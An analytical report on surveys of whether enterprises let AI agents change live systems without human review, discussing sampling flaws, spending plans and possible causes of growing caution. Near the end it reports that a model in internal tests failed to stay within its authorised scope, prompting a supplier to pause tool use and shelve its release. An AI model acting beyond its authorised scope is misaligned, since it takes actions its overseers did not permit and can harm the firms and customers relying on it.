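VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked its readers and panel members in July and again in August whether they let agents change live systems after automated tests but no human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share who already did so or were building towards it within a year fell from 75% to 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Both results exclude organisations that don't deploy autonomous agents.

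About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at organisations with such agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way on the 56%. If the July group was about as large, chance alone would not normally produce a fall of 19 points.

But neither sample was random, and different people answered each time. Plumb notes that the August group had more people with the final say over buying AI. This difference can't explain the fall, because such buyers were more willing than average to drop review in July (88% compared with 75% overall), so a larger share of them should have raised the August figure.

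The share using OpenAI's own tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is another reason for doubt. Companies rarely adopt a new testing system that quickly, so it seems more likely that the two groups came from different kinds of firms. Planned spending hardly changed. In July, 31% expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability, compared with 30% in August.

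The 56% also combines current practice with plans. In August, 32% of organisations with agents already allowed some unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. A firm gives up much less by postponing such a plan than by bringing back its reviewers.

If firms did become more cautious, the July failures are one possible reason, since they became public between mid-July and the end of the month. But Plumb says the data can't establish a cause. Firms' own failures are another possible reason. Among organisations that test agents before release, 61% had at least one AI product pass those tests and then cause a problem for customers within the past year. Managers may learn more from such failures than from news about a hacking test.

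Survey opinion can also swing quickly the other way. PYMNTS (2026) reports that in August 2025 nearly all surveyed firms refused to give agents any meaningful authority, but by November nearly 40% of product leaders would allow some autonomous access. Firms' actual practice probably didn't change that much in three months.

Other evidence from after the July failures shows no collapse in demand. Vanson Bourne interviewed the 3,600 managers in Avanade's survey in August and September, and more than half still said their AI could act without routine review. Anthropic's revenue and the use of Salesforce's AI credits also kept growing fast, so companies were still buying agents, whatever they had decided about reviewing them.

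### A supplier withholds autonomy

In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they used software tools, which it defined broadly. It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A model without such tools can still answer questions, so the pause came close to a strict tool-only rule for OpenAI's best models.

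Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up or postponed the revenue from a new model, presumably because it expected harm such as lawsuits, new regulation and lost trust to cost it more than the release would earn. The decision resembles a firm's choice to keep a reviewer, except that the supplier made it for every customer.

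The decision is weak evidence of what customers wanted, because they could never buy the model. It also came too late to affect some of the surveys published afterwards. EY, for example, released its results in December but had surveyed the leaders between 17 July and 19 August.

If use of autonomous agents falls after such a decision, buyers may have lost interest, or suppliers may have stopped offering what buyers still want. Prices could help distinguish these explanations, because weaker demand would push vendors to charge less for the agents still on sale, while a shortage of capable agents would let them charge more.
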